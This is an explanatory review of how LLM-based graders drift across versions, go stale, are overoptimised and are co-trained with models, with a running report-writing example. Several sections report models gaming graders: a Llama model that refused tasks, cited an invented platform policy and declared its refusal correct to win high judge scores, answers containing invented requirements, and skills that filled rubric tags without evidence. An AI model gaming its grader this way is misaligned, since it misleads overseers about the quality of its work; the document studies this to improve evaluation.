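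Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 SD on the anchors but by only 0.11 SD on the pool, where the interval included zero. Zhang and Yang call the direction suggestive because it did not survive their correction for multiple tests. The average combines opposite shifts, with Gemma 4 stricter by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient by 0.43 SD on the third they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang correctly class this as a change of order, but it was apparently also an improvement. A judge that had become better at telling strong proposals from weak ones should shift this way, and of the six judges Gemma 4 agreed best with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others.

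Mistral Small 3.2 lost its resolution, giving 93% of the pool the same score, and the gap between clean and flawed anchors fell from 0.73 to 0.24. Its average was also more lenient by 0.45 SD, but an average means little when nearly all the scores are the same. The judge still wrote a different and specific rationale for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. It failed when converting its assessment into a number. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored some of the spread, and the same judge's scores had a normal range on a set of 48 code-review tasks. A team that tested it only on code, or only read its rationales, would have missed the problem.

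Many teams use a judge to pick the best work rather than to pass or fail it. When Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals under each version, 37% of the selection changed for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this turnover is chance, because a judge's scores vary when it marks the same work twice. The old Mistral was especially inconsistent and changed 38% of its own selection on a second pass. In a separate analysis that allowed for chance, the new version accounted for about 12 percentage points of the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Total turnover in that analysis was between 34% and 52% for the three pairs, so the 59% for Mistral is best treated as a high estimate. Because 93% of proposals were tied under Mistral, its top 30% depends mostly on how the team breaks ties.

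These results give a rough idea of how each failure could change the report-writing team's pass rate. If scores follow a normal curve and 42% of reports now pass, raising every score by 0.33 SD, as in the Qwen update, would take the pass rate to about 55%. That would account for 13 points of the team's 18-point rise, even if the reports were no better. A change in how the grader ranks the reports may leave the pass rate the same but change which reports pass. After a collapse like Mistral's, at least 93% of reports would pass if the common score meets the pass mark, and at most 7% would pass if it doesn't.

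Recalibrating Qwen with a simple conversion fitted to 40 or more proposals from the pool typically removed about three quarters or more of the average shift. But for both Qwen and Gemma, even a conversion fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. A team can therefore correct Qwen's average and still be wrong about particular reports. Zhang and Yang also propose an audit of about 200 judge calls to diagnose the type of failure before a new judge goes into use.

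### Why the same facts did not restore the old scores

The new judges might have scored differently because their training data contained more relevant information. It may have included the published version of a proposal, or later evidence that a method does not work. Qwen 3.6 correctly identified 29% of the proposals it was asked about, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. If the extra information were the whole explanation, giving both versions the same information should have made their scores converge.

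Zhang and Yang tried this with the Qwen and Gemma pairs on 128 proposals. A model from a different family extracted a packet of neutral facts from each proposal, and both versions of the judge received the same packet. The gap between the versions shrank only from 0.32 to 0.24 SD for Qwen and from 0.26 to 0.23 SD for Gemma. Control packets of the same form, containing general statements about the research area and nothing about the proposal, reduced the gap at least as much, to 0.15 SD in both pairs. The difference between the two kinds of packet was small enough to be chance. The slight reduction seems to have come from having a list of statements in the prompt, whatever they were about.

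They favour the explanation that the versions differ in how they turn an assessment into a score. Giving the versions the same facts would not remove that difference. They then gave the judges short lists of each proposal's defects, which should affect a score more than neutral facts do. An exploratory comparison suggested that these lists narrowed the gap. A preregistered repeat with the Mistral pair found no such effect, although its interval was too wide to rule one out.

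There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The fact packets were designed to avoid anything evaluative and touched on only about 5% of the risks that the human reviewers had identified, so evidence chosen by an expert might have done more. The rationales also suggest that some of the change came before the scoring step. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the two versions' rationales for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. It found that the rationales had the same substance and only the score differed in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the new judge cited different defects. No human checked these comparisons, but if they are right, the newer judges often read the proposal differently as well as marking it on a different scale.

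### Are newer judges harsher?

Zhang and Yang tested the common planning assumption that a newer judge will be stricter, which sounds plausible because a more capable model should notice more faults. Besides the three pairs above, they tested two pairs of commercial models. Sunkavalli measured five more changes on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of judge | Average shift | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
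| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 SD | Zhang and Yang |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Uncertain (stricter by 0.11 SD) | Zhang and Yang |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient by 0.45 SD, with scores collapsed | Zhang and Yang |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Stricter by 0.73 SD | Zhang and Yang |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | More lenient by 0.42 SD | Zhang and Yang |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | More lenient by 45 points of 1,000 | Sunkavalli |
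| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Stricter by 133 points | Sunkavalli |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Stricter by 19 points | Sunkavalli |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | More lenient by 125 points | Sunkavalli |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | Stricter by 71 points | Sunkavalli |

Five of the ten changes made the judge more lenient, four made it stricter and one was unclear, so the assumption is false as a rule. The table can't show whether newer judges are stricter on average, because ten changes that two research teams happened to choose are not a representative sample, and the DeepSeek pair compares a cheaper model with a more capable one rather than an old version with a new one. Even a single product's history is a poor guide, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next.

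Some of the shifts are large enough to dominate a before-and-after comparison. By the same normal-curve estimate as before, a grader change like the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would lower a 42% pass rate to about 18%. In the experiment, the two versions gave different pass/fail results for 33% of the proposals when the pass mark was 6.

Zhang and Yang offer an explanation for why the scores moved in different directions. The old Qwen had marked clean proposals too low and the old Gemma had marked flawed ones too high, so correcting these mistakes would make the new Qwen look more lenient and the new Gemma look stricter. This interpretation was made after the fact and rests on two cases, but it would explain why a team can't predict which way scores will move just from knowing that a judge is newer, or even better. The type of work also matters, since the Qwen update that was clearly more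 lenient on proposals produced no detectable shift on the code-review tasks.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), an earlier audit, bears on the related belief that newer judges are more accurate. It compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of examples with human or reference labels. In three of the sets, the judge had to pick the better of two answers. This requires no pass mark, so the results show how well a judge tells better answers from worse ones, but not whether it is harsh.

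Replacing the smallest Qwen3 grader (1.7 billion parameters) with the next size up (4 billion) raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. The largest (32 billion) reached 68%. But on another set, PandaLM, the largest was no better than the smallest, at 77% against 78%. Accuracy on the paired comparisons never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points between one MiniMax release and the next. Of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and both were the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next. The audit therefore shows that an upgrade does not reliably bring a visible improvement, though tests of this size could have missed small gains in the other steps.

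The more accurate judges had weaker biases. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 changed its verdict in 32% of cases and the MiniMax models in 12% to 15%. Their measure of how far meaningless padding sways a judge fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. Upgrading to a more accurate judge could change the report-writing team's comparison in a way that no average would capture. If the retrained model pads its reports more than the old one did, a judge less swayed by length will lower the new model's score by more than the old model's.

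## Would it be enough to keep the grader fixed?

The report-writing team could keep the old judge, with its weights, prompt, rubric and pass mark unchanged, and use it to score both models' reports. If the pass rate still rose from 42% to 60%, the rise could not be due to a new version of the judge.

The team would still not know how many of the new reports are acceptable. A frozen judge gives the same report the same mark, apart from chance, but its error rates depend on which model wrote the reports. Suppose the judge always catches invented statistics and never catches misquoted sources. If misquoted sources are the only fault in 10% of the old model's unacceptable reports but in 40% of the new model's, then f, the share of unacceptable reports that pass, rises from 10% to 40%. That is enough to produce the 60% without any improvement in the reports.

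The same can happen when the grader is a few lines of code. In a small experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters trained on 100 school maths problems, earning a reward whenever the correct answer appeared inside a pair of tags that the prompt had requested. Accuracy under this tag rule rose from 10% to 27%, but the share of answers that used the tags also rose, from 42% to 89%. A second rule, which ignored the tags and took the last number in the text as the answer, put accuracy at 26.5% before training and 28.2% after. The tag rule had been rejecting correct answers that lacked the tags (in a sample of 500 answers, it credited only 31% of the correct ones), so the training mostly raised t and barely changed q.

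Another run rewarded the model only for using the tags. Tag use rose from 44% to 100%, while accuracy under the last-number rule fell from 23% to 2.5%. Whether either run succeeded depends on the metric. Each result comes from a single training run, so the sizes of the changes may not repeat.

### Training against a fixed grader

Reinforcement learning generates many outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the grader wrongly rewards some feature, outputs with that feature will become more common.

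Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a way to measure this effect that later experiments have copied. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" grader labelled pairs of outputs, which they used to train smaller "proxy" graders with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a frozen proxy and scored its outputs with both graders. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

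One of their two methods of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β·d)

where d measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is the rate at which the gain wears off. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the outputs are worse than before any optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data gave better gold scores.

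A gap between the two scores can appear even if the model hasn't exploited anything. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise, the highest-scoring outputs will partly be those whose noise happened to be high, so selecting them will raise the gold score by less than the proxy's. With the simplest kind of noise, however, the gold score would still keep rising. Because it fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the proxies' errors must have been of a more harmful kind.

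### When the check is fooled too

In that design, the gold grader is right by definition. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design with recent judge models. They also read the outputs and found a problem that the gold grader had missed.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, as their gold judge. It scored answers to users' instructions from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others were *reasoning judges*, which write out their thinking before scoring and had learned to do this by imitating the gold judge's thinking. Liu and colleagues then froze each judge and used it to supply the rewards for training three small language models. The training lasted up to 1,200 steps, during which the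 gold judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

A team choosing between these judges by the usual test would have seen little difference. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. The test used answers that other models had written before any training against the judges.

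The two kinds of judge had very different effects in training. Most models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. A larger judge only delayed the collapse. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge detailed rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but the model trained with it still failed in the same way. A judge's accuracy on existing work was a poor guide to its accuracy on work from models trained to score well with it.

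The models trained with reasoning judges also got high scores from the gold judge. These scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Based on the scores alone, reasoning judges would seem to have solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs from one of the models, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it did the task in none of them. Asked for an essay on habits for success, it refused, cited a platform policy it had made up to forbid such essays, and added an assessment declaring the refusal correct. The gold judge gave such outputs high marks. Its prompt already contained rules against manipulative answers, because some had appeared in earlier trials. The researchers added rules against this specific pattern and changed the prompt's format and structure, but the judge still failed to catch it.

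The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's. The judge was GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6% against a baseline of Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. But a second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Its outputs included invented requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's. The models trained from Qwen did not do as well on the benchmark, so this kind of training does not always produce such an effective trick.

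Training with one judge and keeping a second, unused one for the final test would not by itself give the report-writing team an independent check. Liu and colleagues took this precaution. Their gold judge supplied no rewards during the models' training, and the test prompts were new, yet it favorably rated a model that no longer performed its task.

It is less clear how much the exploit depended on the link between the judges. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written thinking, the resulting models fooled only the judges that trained them, and the models' gold scores fell. Perhaps judges that imitated the gold judge's thinking also picked up its weaknesses, so the same tricks worked on both. This cannot fully explain the success against GPT-4.1, which none of the judges had imitated. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because they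 come from the same developer. The experiment does not show that a judge from another company would have been fooled.

### Why different judges make the same mistakes

Judges often err on the same items even when nobody has trained one to imitate another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the errors of nine judge models on about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

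The usual way to express such overlap is the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and as only one if ρ is 1. The average correlation in the panel was 0.39, so its nine judges count as about 2.2 independent ones.

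*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) made a similar calculation for ten judges with public weights and found that they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families did not remove the shared errors, and neither did varying their prompts or training seeds. Variety may still help a little, since judges from the same family overlapped more than others in one of the datasets.

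A second judge therefore adds some evidence, but less than a fully independent one would. It may add even less after training. The figures above come from ordinary outputs, whereas training against one judge selects for outputs that judge scores highly. If the second judge shares a weakness that the model has learned to exploit, that weakness may now affect most of the model's outputs, even if it rarely mattered before.

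Shared errors also affect how a judge treats models of different ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to mark other models' answers to questions with known answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. If a team keeps one judge while its model overtakes the judge in ability, the judge could therefore go from overrating the model to underrating it, and the score would rise by less than the work had improved.

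### Graders that go stale

A judge can lose accuracy in this way even if it isn't used to train the model. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2025) tested whether judges trained on answers from older, weaker models can still grade answers from newer, stronger ones.

They used a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. The weaker models solved a problem on about 25% of attempts and the stronger ones on about 45%. Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one by the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Using the same model for both answers prevented the judge from succeeding by recognising whose style was whose. Singh and colleagues trained some judges on pairs from weak models and others on pairs from strong models, and defined two measures:

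FutureProof = (accuracy of the weak-trained judge on strong answers) − (its accuracy on weak answers)

RefreshAdvantage = (accuracy of the strong-trained judge on strong answers) − (accuracy of the weak-trained judge on strong answers)

FutureProof measures how a fixed judge's accuracy changes as the models improve. A negative value means the judge has become less accurate. RefreshAdvantage measures how much accuracy a team could gain by training the judge on up-to-date answers.

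Singh and colleagues tried three base models for the judge and three methods of training. In all nine combinations, FutureProof was negative and RefreshAdvantage was positive. Retraining helped least when the judge learned only to imitate correct verdicts. It helped most with direct preference optimisation, which also shows the judge incorrect verdicts to avoid. With that method, the gain was 4.3 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters and 7.6 points for one with 24 billion.

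The judges trained on weak answers seem to have had trouble with strong ones largely because the new work differed from what they were trained on. Judges of both kinds did best on the sort of work they had learned from. With one exception, the judges trained on strong answers were more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones, whereas any judge would have done worse on strong answers if strong models' mistakes were simply harder to spot.

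The experiment simulates the passage of time by switching between weaker and stronger models, and it covers only mathematics and judges trained specially for the task. The performance of a large general-purpose judge working from a prompt might change differently over time. Because the judges only picked the better of two answers, a team can't use the results to predict whether its pass rate would rise or fall.

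Suppose that, in the running example, retraining really did raise the share of acceptable reports to 62.5%, but the frozen judge was worse at telling the new reports apart, passing 78% of the acceptable ones (t) and 22% of the unacceptable ones (f). The pass rate would be 0.625 × 78% + 0.375 × 22% = 57%, not 60%. A frozen judge can therefore hide part of a real improvement, so the team can't assume that it always overrates the new model.

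### How far a fixed grader's error rates can move

Most experiments on judge models have no reliable way to tell whether each output is correct, so a frozen grader's error rates are hard to track during training. Formal mathematics is an exception because Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the last, can provide a verdict to treat as correct.

In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) wanted to speed up the training of a model that writes such proofs. Lean took about 420 seconds to check a batch, so they trained neural evaluators to predict its verdicts. When an evaluator had finished its batch, they kept the verdicts Lean had already returned and used the evaluator's predictions for the rest. They compared three evaluators and kept each one fixed throughout. ModernBERT is a small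 classifier with 395 million parameters. The one-token evaluator is a model with 8 billion parameters that outputs only "true" or "false". The cascade combines a one-token model with a second model that predicts Lean's comments on the proof, and it accepts a proof only if both models do.

Each evaluator had its own training run. Afterwards, the researchers checked all the proofs from three points in each run with Lean.

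| Evaluator | False-pass rate, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Accuracy, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 87.9% | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| One-token | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 81.1% | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 58.2% | 29.0% | 33.7% |

All three became more lenient towards invalid proofs, even though their weights and thresholds stayed fixed. The cascade had been 87.8% accurate on a separate benchmark of 68,932 proofs. Its accuracy was close to that at step 25 but about 6 points lower by step 125. Between steps 125 and 250, its accuracy hardly changed but its false-pass rate rose by another 3.2 points, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed that increase.

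Changes of this size would matter to the report-writing team. With 60% of reports unacceptable, an 11.1-point increase in f, like the cascade's, would add 6.7 points to the pass rate without any improvement in the reports. A 37.1-point increase, like the one-token evaluator's, would add 22.3 points, more than the whole rise from 42% to 60%.

ModernBERT's figures are the most extreme. By step 125 it accepted almost every proof, so its accuracy of 29% must be close to the share of proofs that were valid. Anyone relying on its verdicts would have seen a near-perfect score. But when Lean checked the results on a standard set of 488 problems, the first-attempt success rate of the model ModernBERT helped train had fallen from 53.8% before training to 48.4% after about 170 steps.

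Real improvement is still possible when the false-pass rate rises. The model trained with the cascade improved from 53.8% to 62.2%, almost the same as the 62.4% that Milikic and colleagues got with Lean's verdicts alone, and a second run with a different seed reached 62.7%. The model trained with the one-token evaluator reached 57.6%. Lean's verdicts must have helped the cascade's model, since they covered about 43% of the proofs in its run. When the cascade supplied all the verdicts, the model still improved, but only to 59.0%.

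The table can't show why the error rates rose. The model may have learned to exploit the evaluators' mistakes, and Milikic and colleagues consider the behaviour of the two weaker evaluators consistent with this. Or the model's failed proofs may have come to look less like those the evaluators had learned from, as with Singh's stale judges. Both could have happened in the same run. The three runs also differed in how many verdicts came from Lean, so the evaluators' quality may not fully explain the difference between the runs.

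### What freezing the grader does buy

Keeping the grader fixed still rules out one explanation for a higher score. Milikic and colleagues could attribute the rise in false passes to the proofs because each evaluator did not change between steps 25 and 250. If they had also updated the evaluators, the same table would have mixed the effects of the new proofs and the new evaluators. For the report-writing team, a rise under a frozen judge could mean that the reports are better or that they benefit from the judge's mistakes, but not that the judge has become more lenient.

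Keeping the judge fixed also lets others repeat the comparison. As long as the team keeps the reports and has access to the exact version of the judge, a colleague can score both sets again next year and should get the same two pass rates, apart from chance. The team can also score a third model's reports with the same judge, without converting between scales. If the judge runs on a provider's servers, this is possible only until the provider withdraws that version.

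A frozen grader is probably most useful when the model has changed little and the grader had no part in training it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy and gold scores rose together at first and diverged only after further optimisation. But the proxy score did not show when the gold score had peaked, so a team with only a frozen grader would not know whether its model had passed that point.

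The longer a team keeps the same grader, the less the latest model's work may resemble the work the grader was built for. Singh and colleagues' judges regained accuracy when retrained on newer answers. Milikic and colleagues likewise suggest updating their evaluators between training rounds, using the Lean verdicts from each round. Either update may make the grader more accurate, but the team would again be comparing two models under two different graders.

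## What happens when the model and the grader are trained together?

Some developers update the grader before it becomes outdated, in every round of the model's training, so the two change together by design.

One reason is that much open-ended work has no trusted grader to start from. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it hard to design a reward for training a model to write research reports.

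The other reason is that a fixed grader stops being useful even if the model never exploits it. Many training methods generate several answers to the same prompt and reward each answer for scoring above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found identical scores in about a quarter of such groups, even though its method kept updating the rubrics. In 95.5% of the groups with identical scores, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The rubrics no longer distinguished between answers because the model now met nearly all the criteria.

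In an early version of joint training, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model answer prompts and score its own answers. They then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, accept that this can work but warn that it may reinforce the model's biases as a grader. For example, a model that overrates long answers will label them as better and then learn from those labels.

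### One round of the loop

J-Zero is a recent system that tries to avoid this problem. It has a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers from 0 to 1. The Challenger and Solver start as copies of the same language model, and the Judge starts as an existing reward model. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes tasks, the Solver answers each one several times, and the Judge scores the answers. Training rewards the Challenger for tasks on which the Solver scores badly, with penalties for repetitive or malformed tasks.
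2. The system selects the tasks on which the Solver's scores vary most and trains the Solver to score higher on them. The Judge stays fixed during these first two steps.
3. The system builds pairs of answers to tasks it has set aside and trains the Judge to score one answer in each pair above the other.
4. The next round begins with the updated Challenger, Solver and Judge.

The labels in the third step depend on how each answer was produced, not on the Judge's own scores. In half of the pairs, the system labels the Solver's answer as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, the Challenger splits the task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The system labels this combined answer as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

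These labels are assumptions, so Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the better answer in each pair. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger but only 21.1% of those that favoured the combined answer. By this measure, only a little more than half of the labels used in the Judge's first update were right. The combined answers won most comparisons from the fourth round onwards, eventually reaching 70% to 80%, while the Solver's win rate over the Challenger fell to about 66%.

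The Judge's average score doesn't measure the Solver's progress, because the tasks get harder and both the answers and the Judge change from one round to the next. Some systems limit this problem by changing the grader less often. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that improves AI agents and their evaluators together. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this system keeps the evaluation fixed within each stage of its search and changes it only between stages, so only scores from the same stage come from the same grader.

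### How leniency can enter

In J-Zero, the Judge could become more lenient without any penalty in its training. If y⁺ is the answer that should win and y⁻ the one that should lose, the quantity that the training minimises for each pair is

L = −log σ(J(y⁺) − J(y⁻))

where J is the Judge's raw score and σ is the function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two raw scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score leaves L unchanged. If all raw scores rose by 1, an answer that used to get 0.50 after conversion would get 0.73. The Solver's training might hardly notice, because it compares answers within a group, but anyone plotting the average score would see a large improvement.

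A loop can also favour leniency directly. Suppose the report-writing team tries a new rubric every week and keeps it if the current model's pass rate goes up. Loosening the rubric raises the pass rate even when the reports are no better, so a rubric that passes every report would do best under this rule. *DecoEvo*, another system that updates a model's instructions and its rubrics together, starts from this problem and warns that "apparent progress can come from making the rubric easier to satisfy".

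To prevent this, the developers need to *anchor* the grader's updates, which means rewarding the grader for agreeing with something that neither the model nor the grader can change.

### A grader anchored to ten examples

The most informative experiment on anchoring is in *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its system, Double Ratchet, improves an AI model by giving it *skills*, written instructions that the model looks up as it works, while the model's weights stay fixed. Double Ratchet takes this method from the same group's earlier system, described in *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), and adds a second loop that builds the grader.

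The grader combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault. One may check whether a program crashes, and another whether a report makes a claim without citing evidence. Each detector reports a fault, reports none or abstains. Work passes if the combined result is no fault, so a pass means only that the grader found none of the faults its detectors look for.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on Python programming, database queries and report writing. For each, they divided the tasks into three sets:

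- The *training set* has 59 to 73 tasks without labels. The model practises on them and the evolving grader marks its attempts.
- The *reference set* has ten items, five good and five bad. Each task comes with a model answer, and a "teacher" model labels the work by comparing it with that answer. These are the only labels used to develop the grader.
- The *locked test set* has 40 to 48 tasks. Unit tests score the programs, an official comparison of results scores the queries, and a rubric scores the reports. The grader's development never uses this set.

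The grader loop proposes new combinations of detectors and keeps the one with the highest value of

S = A(ref) × A(train)^w − λ·C

A(ref) is how often the combination agrees with the ten reference labels, and A(train) is how often it agrees with the majority of the detectors on the unlabelled work. C is the size of the combination, and w and λ are constants that weight the last two terms. The formula doesn't include the model's score, so leniency alone doesn't raise a grader's score. A grader that passed everything would agree with only five of the ten reference labels.

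Two checks enforce the anchor. The first excludes any candidate that gives no usable verdict on the reference set, and the second excludes any that passes everything, fails everything or always abstains.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the same skill loop with the true grader for the programs and queries, and with the best available rubric for the reports. Without access to these better graders, Double Ratchet achieved 106% of that loop's improvement on the locked test set for programs, 110% for queries and 88% for reports. For the programs and queries, the difference between the two loops was small enough to be due to chance.

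These percentages are imprecise. Each comes from three runs, and a single round's score on so few tasks can be off by about five points through chance. The percentages also compare the best round of each loop, and chance will usually have raised that round's score. If chance adds a similar amount to both peaks, it moves the ratio towards 100%. For example, if the real gains were 10 and 20 points and chance added 8 to each, retention would appear to be 64% when it was really 50%. The skills are also not fully independent of the locked set, because the skill loop uses that set in its rule for undoing harmful changes, although such reversals were rare.

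### Why the task score did not reveal a broken grader

Zhang and colleagues then removed the guards. In all three runs on report writing, the loop selected a detector that almost never found a fault, and the resulting grader passed 94% to 100% of the training attempts, compared with 75% to 83% with the guards in place. Without the guards, a candidate could apparently get a perfect agreement score by not giving usable verdicts on the reference items.

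The grader did not collapse when the guards were kept but new detectors were no longer filtered and useless ones were no longer removed. The extra detectors did little harm because they affected the verdicts only if the loop selected them, and the anchor made the loop less likely to select bad ones.

The models trained with the broken graders did as well on the locked test set as those trained with the anchored ones. The broken graders did not score that set, so it correctly showed that the models had improved. A model can improve without an accurate grader, because practising on the tasks and writing down useful instructions helped even when the grader passed nearly everything.

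On the database queries, the grader agreed with the true verdicts on only 50% of the locked items, yet the model improved as much as it did with the true grader. Zhang and colleagues explain that failed attempts came with specific error messages, which helped the model write better skills even if the grader sorted passes from fails badly. A model's improvement therefore does not show that the grader it trained with is accurate.

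Suppose the report-writing team trained its model and grader together, the share of acceptable reports really rose to 62.5%, and the grader ended up passing every report. A locked test with trusted answers would confirm the improvement. But if the team then used the grader to decide which reports to send to clients, 37.5% of the reports sent would be unacceptable. The team therefore needs a separate test for the grader.

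A broken grader may do more harm in other systems. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines Ratchet's rule for removing skills that no longer help. The rule's guarantee assumes unbiased information about which skills have failed, but the paper argues that a judge model often cannot provide it. A lenient judge could therefore let bad skills accumulate.

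In the same experiment, the grader also became less accurate because the model got better. With an early prompt, most of the faulty database queries failed to run, and the grader's verdicts matched the true ones on 85% of the locked items. Zhang and colleagues then gave the model a fuller description of the databases, which raised its success rate from 21% to 33% before any skills were added. Most of the remaining faulty queries ran but returned the wrong values, which the detectors could not identify, and the match rate fell to 50%.

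For reports, agreement reached 84%, but the test only required the grader to fail reports the model wrote before it had any skills and pass the reference answers paired with them. The test included none of the improved model's reports, so it could not show whether the grader's errors had come to favour them.

### When the skills gamed the rubric

The report-writing experiment went wrong in a second way. Its rubric rewarded tags that link a claim to its evidence. In the first runs, the skills raised the rubric score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because they led the model to write the tag in place of the number it was meant to support. At the peak, about 30% of the tags had no number beside them. The model also invented confident forecasts, which satisfied a style criterion.

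Zhang and colleagues discovered this because they kept one judge, Claude Opus 4.8, out of both loops. It compared each new report with the one written for the same task before the model had any skills. Each pair was judged in both orders, and a report won only if it won both times. Excluding ties, the new reports won 12.2% of the comparisons.

The fix added a detector for empty tags (those without numbers) and clearer feedback on how to use tags. The share of empty tags fell to about 1%, and the rubric score rose slightly to 0.85. But the outside judge's results hardly changed, and the new reports still won only 12.6% of comparisons.

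This time the judge was mostly at fault. Its explanations showed that it was penalising the tags themselves, which the task required and a later step would turn into normal text. Zhang and colleagues rewrote its instructions to explain the format, while still telling it to treat empty tags and invented figures as defects, and had it judge the same reports again.

| New reports' win rate over the original reports | Judge with general instructions | Judge told about the format |
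|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

A team that changed the reports and the judge's instructions together would have seen the win rate rise from 12.2% to 77.0%. Crediting all 65 points to the repair would be misleading. As the table shows, explaining the format to the judge would have added 39.3 points without the repair. The repair added 25.5 points when the judge's instructions explained the format and 0.4 points when the instructions were general.

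The repair's effect is probably real, since the empty tags nearly disappeared and a judge that understood the format preferred the result. But Zhang and colleagues rewrote the instructions after reading the judge's complaints, and they do not report having people check which reports were better. The comparisons also cover only 48 different report sections, and the judge saw many versions of each from different runs.

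All the models in the experiment were versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 did the work, wrote the skills and labelled the reference set, and a newer version was the outside judge. The judge may therefore have shared some of Opus 4.7's blind spots.

### Did the models improve in newer systems?

The papers on J-Zero and two other recent systems claim improvements in both the model and the grader. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models for writing and role play. Every five training steps, an AI agent reviews the model's recent output and may revise the grading criteria, how they are scored or how the scores are combined. The system tests each proposed version and the current one on the same outputs, and keeps the current one unless a proposal is better. The judge model that applies the criteria stays the same, but if the grader includes the criteria and scoring rules as well as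 the judge, each revision creates a new grader.

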